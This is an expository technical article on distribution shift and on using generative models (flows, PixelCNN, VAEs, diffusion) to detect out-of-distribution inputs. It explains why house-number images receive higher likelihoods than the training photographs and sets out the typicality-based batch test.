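# Generative models for detecting distribution shift and learning robust representations

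## Distribution shift and the generative models used against it

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training set, which does not guarantee similar accuracy on data from elsewhere. A generative model learns the distribution of the data, including which inputs are probable and, in most cases, how to produce new ones. Some researchers use generative models to check whether new data resemble the training data. Others use what the model has learned, or the examples it can generate, to keep a classifier accurate after the data have changed.

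In one experiment from *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor. The training patches came from 30 slides at three hospitals. The network classified 93.2% of other patches from those slides correctly. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which the team had picked because its slides looked most unlike the rest. Random guessing would score 50%. To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, the team moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. Earlier work suggests that slides from different hospitals differ mainly in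 the dyes used to stain the tissue.

The problem persists in larger models. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models, large networks that others reuse for many tasks. The hospital of origin was easier to predict from the models' features than the type of cancer, and classification errors traced back to images of other classes from the same hospital. A robustness index, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it, measures how far biology outweighs the hospital of origin in determining which images lie close together in a model's feature space. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), additional training against stain and scanner differences raised the index for every model,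 by 0.048 to 0.366. The improved models tended towards about 0.9, with only small changes in how well their features separated the classes.

### Kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. In experiments, the OOD data are usually a second dataset.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning, as at the fifth hospital, where the stain looks different but tumor is still tumor. Semantic shift introduces inputs that belong to none of the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs, which has no correct answer available. OOD data that closely resemble the training data are called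 near-OOD. A standard pairing is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes.

In subpopulation shift the same groups occur in training and in use, but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d ,$$

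where $P_d$ is the distribution of group $d$ and $q_d$ its share. Subpopulation shift changes the shares and leaves each $P_d$ alone. Their example is a classifier of toxic online comments that is right 92.2% of the time overall and 56.0% of the time in the worst of the groups defined by the demographic identities that a comment mentions. The overall figure would mislead anyone who used the classifier on a forum where such comments are common. A new hospital can bring several kinds of shift together, since its patients may be older or sicker and its mix of cancer subtypes different, on top of the stain.

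Researchers use several related names for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve "open-set recognition" for systems that must also label the familiar inputs correctly, and "anomaly detection" for cases where the training data may already contain a few abnormal examples. They add that researchers use the terms interchangeably.

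### Detecting a shift and surviving one

A system can face three tasks when the data change. It may have to flag a single foreign input, such as a slide from an organ it has never seen. It may have to decide whether a whole batch has shifted, such as whether a laboratory's slides from last week still resemble those from last year. Or it may have to keep predicting correctly despite the shift, without flagging it. Batches are easier to judge than single inputs because averaging over $n$ independent inputs reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. A change too slight to notice in one slide can therefore be clear in the mean of a hundred. However, a batch test cannot identify which slide is unusual.

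Flagging foreign inputs and predicting through a shift can demand opposite things of a model's representation, the internal features on which its predictions rest. One recipe for robust prediction is to make the features the same everywhere. CORAL, a method that Koh and colleagues tried on the tissue slides, adds a penalty during training whenever the means and covariances of the features differ between hospitals. Suppose it worked perfectly, for new hospitals as well. A detector that reads those features could then never report a new stain, because the features would no longer carry it. (In practice it did not work: accuracy at the fifth hospital was 59.5%, against 70.3% for ordinary training.)

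Ordinary training can produce the same blindness by accident. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs as out-of-distribution. The training task does not reward features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. A standard detector based on distance in feature space ranked a random dog picture as more out-of-distribution than a random in-distribution picture with probability 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The pathology models, by contrast, have features that identify the hospital, which are bad for diagnosis but would help detect a shift.

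Not every detectable shift does harm. Koh and colleagues left several real datasets out of their collection, including driving scenes from different places and product reviews from different categories, because accuracy hardly fell. A detector that flagged those shifts would be correct, but it would not help the person running the classifier. Which shifts a detector should flag also depends on the task. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses the tissue slides for a task in which the model trains only on normal tissue and must flag tumor at hospitals it has not seen. Flagging a slide because of its new stain is a mistake in that task, but it would be correct if the goal were to check whether the slides still match the training set.

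### Four families of generative model

Most generative models learn by maximum likelihood or something close to it. The training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ come from an unknown distribution $p^*$, and the model assigns each input a density $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that bring $p_\theta$ closest to $p^*$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, write the distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

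$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n) - H(p^*) .$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ does not depend on the model, so minimizing the divergence amounts to maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training data. A density can exceed 1 at a point, since only its integral over a region is a probability. The integral over all possible inputs must equal 1, so any probability the model assigns to one region is unavailable to the others. However, the formula contains no OOD data, and training does not directly control how the model distributes the remaining probability.

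An autoregressive model cuts the input into a sequence and learns to predict each value from those before it, so that

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) .$$

An autoregressive model predicts the probability of each value given the values before it, and the product of these probabilities is the exact likelihood. PixelCNN does this for the pixels of an image, and most language models do it for text. Generation is slow because the model has to produce the values one at a time.

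A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a short vector of hidden causes $z$ lies behind each input. An encoder network proposes likely values of $z$ for a given $x$, and a decoder network turns $z$ back into an input. The likelihood of $x$ would require a sum over every possible $z$, which is out of reach, so the model maximizes a lower bound instead:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) .$$

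The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ close to a fixed, simple distribution $p(z)$. Averaging over many sampled values of $z$ gives a tighter estimate but takes more computation.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an input to a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length, which should follow a known distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

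$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. In one dimension, if $f$ doubles every number and the outputs follow a standard Gaussian, the inputs are twice as dense as the corresponding outputs, so their density at zero is $2 \times 0.399 \approx 0.80$. For an image, the determinant would normally be impractical to compute. Flows such as Glow avoid this problem by using coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged and use them to calculate the scale factors and offsets for the other half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

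Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to an input and adjusts a network $D_\theta$, the denoiser, to recover the original:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma,\varepsilon}\Big[w(\sigma)\,\big\|D_\theta(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\sigma) - x\big\|^2\Big] ,$$

where $w(\sigma)$ sets the weight of each noise level. The best possible denoiser returns the average of all clean inputs that could lie behind the noisy one, and the direction from the noisy input to that average, divided by $\sigma^2$, is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. This gradient is called the score function. Following it from pure noise, in small steps of falling $\sigma$, produces a new sample. The likelihood does not drop out directly. With suitable weights the denoising loss yields a bound on it, and a numerical solver can estimate it by treating generation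 as a continuous flow.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a fifth well-known family, produce samples without a density that is easy to evaluate, so Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

### From a likelihood to an alarm

Log-likelihoods of images are large and depend on image size, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on test photographs, or about 10,640 bits per picture. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension corresponds to 307 bits per picture, a density ratio of $2^{307}$.

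A detector ranks inputs from ID to OOD by a numerical detection score and flags an input as OOD when its score passes a threshold. The score can be bits per dimension or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Using reconstruction error assumes that the autoencoder will reconstruct familiar inputs well and foreign ones badly. Salehi and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails, and that shifting a perfect reconstruction by a single pixel is enough to produce a high error.

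In a toy example, a detector flags images whose bits per dimension exceed a threshold. Four ID images score 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 4.1, and four OOD images score 3.4, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.6. With the threshold at 3.7, the detector catches three of the four OOD images and raises one false alarm. To catch at least 95% of the OOD images, which here means all four, the threshold has to drop just below 3.4. The detector then also flags the ID images at 3.5 and 4.1, so its false-positive rate at 95% detection is 50%. Many papers swap the roles and report the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs, which is 25% in this example.

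AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input ranks as more foreign than a random ID input. The toy case has four OOD images and four ID images, which make 16 pairs. The OOD image at 3.4 outranks two of the ID images, and the other three OOD images outrank all four, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

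AUROC does not depend on how rare foreign inputs are. If one input in a thousand is foreign, a detector with 95% detection and a 5% false-positive rate will raise about fifty false alarms for each foreign input it catches. Developers also have to set the threshold before they know which foreign inputs will appear. With only ID data, they can fix the false-positive rate, for instance by choosing a threshold that flags 5% of held-out ID inputs, but they cannot know the detection rate.

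### Bishop's proposal

Using a density model to flag inputs that another network may handle unreliably goes back to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop worked on a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids. Industrial users hesitated to adopt such networks because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine operation. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error, devised a measure of novelty and studied how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first suggesting that generative models could detect such inputs, using a one-sided rule that rejects $x$ if $\log p_\theta(x) < \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$.

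Low density means that the classifier had few training examples near the input, so its prediction there is a guess. A density model can also, in principle, detect changes missed by the network that could not tell dogs from cats, because it models every pixel, whether or not the pixel helps predict the labels. For the same reason, it can flag unimportant changes, such as a new stain. Low density also does not prove that the distribution has shifted, because, as Li and colleagues point out, an unusual input can come from a low-density region of the training distribution itself.

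Bishop's rule also assumes that data from outside the training distribution will fall below the threshold. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that modern image models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs they had been trained on.

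## House-number images scored as more likely than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then compared its likelihoods for CIFAR-10's test photographs and for SVHN, a dataset of house-number images of the same size. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where lower means more likely. Another Glow, trained on FashionMNIST's small grayscale pictures of clothing, likewise gave MNIST's handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The table lists the averages in bits per dimension.

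| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Other dataset | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The gap for the model trained on CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods is shifted towards higher values, so a few odd images do not account for the gap. Glow also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its training data when it was trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The ImageNet model also gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet.

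The reversal does not occur when the datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop's rule requires. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.991 for the reverse. A developer who tested only the model trained on SVHN would have concluded that the detector works.

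Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in a PixelCNN and a VAE, so it does not depend on the change-of-variables formula. They also examined the formula's two terms separately in Glow and found that house numbers had a slightly lower density under the Gaussian for $z$ but a much larger log-determinant. To test whether the determinant caused the reversal, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without rescaling them, so that the determinant is the same for every image. House numbers still received higher likelihoods than the training photographs. In the ordinary Glow, they did so throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented the reversal.

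A uniform gray image received the highest likelihood of all. Random noise scored 15.773 bits per dimension, nearly twice the 8 bits needed to store a pixel value uncompressed. So the likelihood can detect some out-of-distribution inputs, namely those more complicated than the training data.

Averaging several models did not help either. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged the densities they gave to each image, and the gap hardly changed. An average of densities is a weak safeguard when likelihoods can differ by hundreds of bits, because the largest of the five dominates the sum. If four models reject an image and one accepts it, the average is a fifth of that one model's density, a loss of only 2.3 bits. Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi, who had found the CIFAR-10 reversal independently, used an ensemble differently in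 *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). Their detection score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] ,$$

where the mean and variance run over the models in the ensemble. An image on which the models disagree scores badly even if its average likelihood is high. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the detection as accurate on some of the difficult dataset pairs. The method does not explain why single models fail.

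### Smaller variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation based on the pixel statistics of the two datasets. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the foreign one. The foreign data are more likely on average if

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] > 0 .$$

To estimate $\Delta$, expand the log-density to second order around some point $x_0$, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$ at that point:

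$$\log p_\theta(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac12\,(x-x_0)^\top H\,(x-x_0) .$$

Averaging over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant term and leaves

$$\Delta \approx g^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the mean squared deviations from $x_0$. Now suppose that both datasets have the same mean and take it as $x_0$. The gradient term vanishes, and each $\Sigma$ becomes an ordinary covariance matrix.

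For a constant-volume flow the determinant contributes nothing to $H$. What remains is the curvature of the Gaussian for $z$, which is $-1/\sigma_\psi^2$ if that Gaussian has variance $\sigma_\psi^2$, multiplied by the squared rate at which $z$ changes with the pixels. Call this rate $\alpha_c$ for color channel $c$. Nalisnick and colleagues compute it from the weights of the flow's convolutions alone. If the covariance matrices are also diagonal, so that correlations between pixels drop out, then

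$$\Delta \approx -\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{q,c}-V_{p^*,c}\big) ,$$

where $V_{q,c}$ is the variance of the pixel values in channel $c$, summed over all positions in the image. The measured sums for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are 49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1, which gives

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big) \ge 0 .$$

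Every term is a square times a positive number, so the sign does not depend on the weights. This is consistent with the gap persisting through training and with the ensemble result, where using five sets of weights made no difference.

The effect appears even in one dimension. Under a standard Gaussian, data with mean zero and variance $V$ have an average log-density of $-0.919 - V/2$. Data with variance 1, which match the model exactly, average $-1.42$. Data with variance 0.25 average $-1.04$ despite not matching the model, because they lie closer to the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN similarly "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Swapping the datasets flips the sign of $\Delta$, consistent with the asymmetry. ImageNet has the largest variance of the color datasets they compared, which is consistent with the high likelihoods that the model trained on it assigned to the others.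 When they reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving the pixel values towards middle gray, the likelihood rose for both.

The derivation depends on strong assumptions, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. The approximation describes the density near an average image, which is a gray blur far from any real photograph. The means are not quite equal, differing by up to about 38 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The Glow model in the main experiment rescales its values, so it is not a constant-volume model.

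Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected to the neglect of correlations. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance along every axis, but the two do not overlap. They fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, a far simpler model than Glow, to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for test photographs and about −199,300 for SVHN, and it separated the datasets with an AUROC of 1.0. On clothing against digits, the AUROC was 0.865. The log-density of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, so the second-order expansion introduces no error here. The result must differ from the prediction for Glow because the simplified formula drops the correlations between pixels and the small differences in the means. Smaller variance therefore does not guarantee higher likelihood, which also depends on the correlations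 a model has learned.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbors

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the reversal to the way coupling layers earn likelihood. If $x_{\text{id}}$ stands for the values that a layer leaves unchanged, the others become

$$y = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\,e^{\,s(x_{\text{id}})} .$$

The scale $s$ adds directly to the log-likelihood, so training favors large values. But a large scale pushes $y$ away from zero, where the Gaussian is densest, unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is already close to zero. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only where $-t$ predicts the hidden pixels well. If the typical error of that prediction is $e$, the best scale is $s = -\log e$, and halving the error raises the log-likelihood by one bit per pixel.

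A layer can easily predict a hidden pixel from its visible neighbors. The usual checkerboard arrangement surrounds every hidden pixel with visible ones, and a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the image shows a shoe or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues visualized the predictions of a small flow trained on clothing and found that they closely matched MNIST digits, although the network had not been trained on any. The largest scales appeared in the background and in patches of uniform color. House-number images contain more such patches than CIFAR-10 photographs do, which would explain why the model assigns them higher likelihood and why a constant image scores highest.

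They also found a less obvious way that the layers predict pixels accurately. They rearranged the layers so that each predicted the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse, which removes most of the help from neighboring pixels. The first layer predicted badly, but later layers produced an almost perfect copy of the missing half, even for digits. A network trained on clothing cannot guess half a digit from the other half. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to make its prediction.

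Maximum likelihood training does not prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density model and any finite set of foreign images, there is another density with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on the foreign ones. Both densities score equally on the training objective, so which one the model ends up near depends on the architecture. Flows do have the capacity to separate datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly, but it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

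If easy pixel prediction causes the reversal, making prediction harder should weaken it. The team inserted a bottleneck into the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, so that their information had to pass through as few as 10 numbers. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing the higher likelihood. A flow trained on faces also improved, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The team also replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A flow trained on the CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of 0.733 against SVHN, compared with 0.060 for the same type of flow trained on pixels. However, this detector relied on labeled data beyond CIFAR-10, because EfficientNet had learned from ImageNet's labels.

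Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN has none. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested the broader idea that local detail dominates the likelihood of any such model. They trained a full PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and a restricted version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within three rows and columns. Samples from the restricted model are locally consistent but have no recognizable content. The restricted model needed 3.25 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.12 for the full model, and both needed 2.13 for SVHN.

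What the full model had learned about objects and layout therefore raised the log-likelihood of its own photographs by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image, but did not raise that of house numbers. Under the full model, the gap between the two datasets was 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,040 bits per image. Even if what it had learned about objects had lowered the score of house numbers by the same 400 bits, they would still have scored far higher than the photographs. The pattern was the same for clothing and digits, where the restriction lowered the log-likelihood of clothing by 0.11 bits per dimension and very slightly raised that of digits.

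Evidence from architectures without convolutions is mixed. Just and Ghosal trained masked autoregressive flows, which use fully connected networks, and these separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly. A small flow reached an AUROC of 0.918 at separating clothing from digits, but a much larger one reached only 0.735. A different, even more flexible fully connected flow scored 0.5. Removing convolutions therefore helps, but a model can lose the benefit as it becomes more flexible.

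### A single-peaked prior for data in clusters

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) investigates the prior, the distribution assumed for $z$, as a possible cause. The prior usually has a single peak, but many datasets fall into separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A smooth invertible map cannot split one connected region into two, so it leaves some density between the clusters, where out-of-distribution inputs may fall.

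Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a flow on two-dimensional points from two well-separated clusters and tested it on points halfway between them. With a one-peaked prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training distribution and −4.87 for the points between the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

The image experiment used only two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class to its own peak before training. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits under Glow (higher means less likely) rose from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits were now scored as less likely than the clothing.

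But another of their experiments counts against the explanation. A model trained only on sneakers has one cluster and needs no bridge to another, so a one-peaked prior should suit it. Yet a Glow model trained this way gave the digits a negative log-likelihood of only 1,595, and one trained only on trousers gave 1,792. A better match between prior and data therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement. Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest that moving the clusters far apart in the space of $z$ forces out-of-distribution inputs out of the high-density regions.

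The remedy also scaled poorly. Single CIFAR-10 classes were too varied for it, so the team split two classes into four clusters each and kept one cluster from each class. With a two-peaked prior, the VAE gave house numbers a lower likelihood than before, but the effect on Glow was small. The prior affects the likelihood a model assigns to images from outside the training distribution, but a mismatched prior is at most a contributing cause of their high scores.

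### The entropy of the foreign data

Bottlenecks and new priors treat the reversal as a defect of the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that part of it lies in the foreign data. The divergence that training minimizes can also be written for a foreign distribution $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(q) .$$

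The divergence measures how badly the model fits the foreign data, which is the quantity needed for detection. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable those data are, regardless of the model. House numbers are simpler than photographs and presumably have much lower entropy. If the difference in entropy exceeds the difference in fit, the foreign data have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data. The same sum explains the result for constant images, whose entropy is minimal. It also explains the asymmetry, because when the datasets are swapped, the training data have the lower entropy.

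A higher average likelihood doesn't guarantee that most foreign images score higher, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often a foreign image outscores a training image. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation, over random pairs, of the foreign image's log-likelihood minus the training image's. When $\mu$ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the foreign image scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. If $\mu$ is 3,300 bits and $\sigma$ is, say, 1,000 bits, this bound is about 91%. Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.055, which means that the foreign image scored higher in 94.5% of pairs.

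*Entropic Issues* contains no experiments, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough calculation. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes SVHN at 2.057 bits per dimension, and one trained on CIFAR-10 encodes it at 2.389. Training on the wrong dataset therefore adds 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. CIFAR-10 photographs encoded by the CIFAR-10 model take 1.407 bits per dimension more than house numbers encoded by the SVHN model, or about 4,320 bits per image. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives the 3,300-bit lead observed for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model. Neither model is perfect, so these differences only approximate the true divergence and entropy terms, but they suggest that the entropy term is several times larger.

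Entropy and pixel correlations together explain why the house numbers score higher. If a model of CIFAR-10 depended on recognizable animals and vehicles, it would fit house numbers so badly that the divergence would far exceed any difference in entropy. The divergence is only about a thousand bits because the rules for predicting neighboring pixels carry over from photographs to house numbers. The variance argument is consistent with this explanation, because a smaller variance means a lower entropy for Gaussians of the same shape.

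Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem first present entropy as a reason even a perfect model could fail, then qualify the claim. If house numbers could not occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give them a high density, so poor fit must be partly responsible unless the two distributions overlap.

### High density with little probability mass

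A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house-number images a higher density than photographs, yet it does not generate house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) try to explain both facts in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The probability of drawing a sample from a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a thin enough region can have a very high density and still almost never produce a sample. The same distinction between density and probability underlies the idea of the typical set.

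They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The one that represents the training data has weight $1-\delta$ and spreads widely, with standard deviation $\sigma$, in two directions. The one that represents foreign data has the tiny weight $\delta$ and spreads widely in only one. In every remaining direction the standard deviation is a very small $\varepsilon$. At their centers, the ratio of foreign to training density is

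$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon} .$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, the density is about a thousand times higher at the foreign center, but only one sample in a thousand comes from there.

A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data spread around it. It should be low for simple images, since there are fewer ways to alter a digit on a black background and keep the image plausible. This explains the asymmetry, because if the foreign images were more complex than the training data, a high density over them would fill a large volume and the model would start generating them.

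To estimate the dimension at an image, Kamkari and colleagues count the directions in which the flow's output moves by more than a threshold when $z$ changes slightly. They calibrate the threshold on the training data. For diffusion models, they use the score function instead. The detector accepts an image as ID only if its likelihood and dimension are both high. As predicted, under a flow trained on clothing, digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower dimensions.

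For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the flow's AUROC rose from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936 with both thresholds, and a diffusion model's rose from 0.064 to 0.944. For clothing against digits, the flow's AUROC rose from 0.073 to 0.951. Where likelihood already worked, as with a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, using both thresholds did not lower the AUROC. The CIFAR-10 flow still had difficulty detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.655. These figures somewhat overstate the method's practical performance. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-positive rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best pair for each rate, which a developer without out-of-distribution data could not identify.

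Kamkari and colleagues regard pixel correlations as complementary to their account. Thin regions of high density could lie anywhere in the space of images, and shared local structure explains why they contain house numbers. Entropy and intrinsic dimension both measure simplicity and lead to the same conclusion. The disagreement is over whether the datasets overlap, as Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On their view, the model's density is badly wrong on the house numbers, but in a volume so small that the model can still fit the training distribution closely.

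Their experiments also showed that the models almost always gave their own generated samples a lower likelihood than both the training data and the foreign data, even when trained on MNIST, where likelihood had seemed to work. Flows may do this because they map smooth natural images, familiar or foreign, to values of $z$ clustered near zero, where the Gaussian is densest, while generated samples come from $z$ drawn across the Gaussian's full spread. Kamkari and colleagues found no conclusive explanation for why diffusion models do the same.

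## Testing whole batches for typical likelihood

A distribution can have its highest density at a point that samples almost never fall near. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, has its highest density at the origin, and its density at distance $r$ from there is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The log-density there is $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the origin. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average for samples.

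Samples almost never fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. Halving the distance from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the density by a factor of about $2^{1662}$, but a thin shell at the shorter distance has $2^{3071}$ times less volume. A sample is therefore about $2^{1409}$ times less likely to fall there.

The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a detector should check whether inputs lie in the model's typical set, and not whether their density is high. They suspected that house numbers lie outside it, which would explain why Glow gave them high likelihoods but never generated them. Typicality has several definitions. Theirs comes from Shannon and applies to a batch of $M$ inputs, which is typical if

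$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - H(p_\theta)\right| \le \epsilon .$$

The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the model's own samples, so a large batch of these samples almost always meets the condition. For a single input under the Gaussian, the condition becomes $\tfrac12\,|3072 - r^2| \le \epsilon$, which describes a shell around the origin with a radius of about 55.4. The origin itself does not meet the condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1,536.

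### The typicality test

Before the detector goes into use, the developer takes four steps:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood of the training data, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw many batches of $M$ inputs, with replacement, from held-out ID data. Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50.
3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
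4. Set the tolerance $\epsilon$ at the 99th percentile of these differences.

The detector then flags a new batch of $M$ inputs if the batch's own difference exceeds the tolerance. Unlike Bishop's rule, it flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

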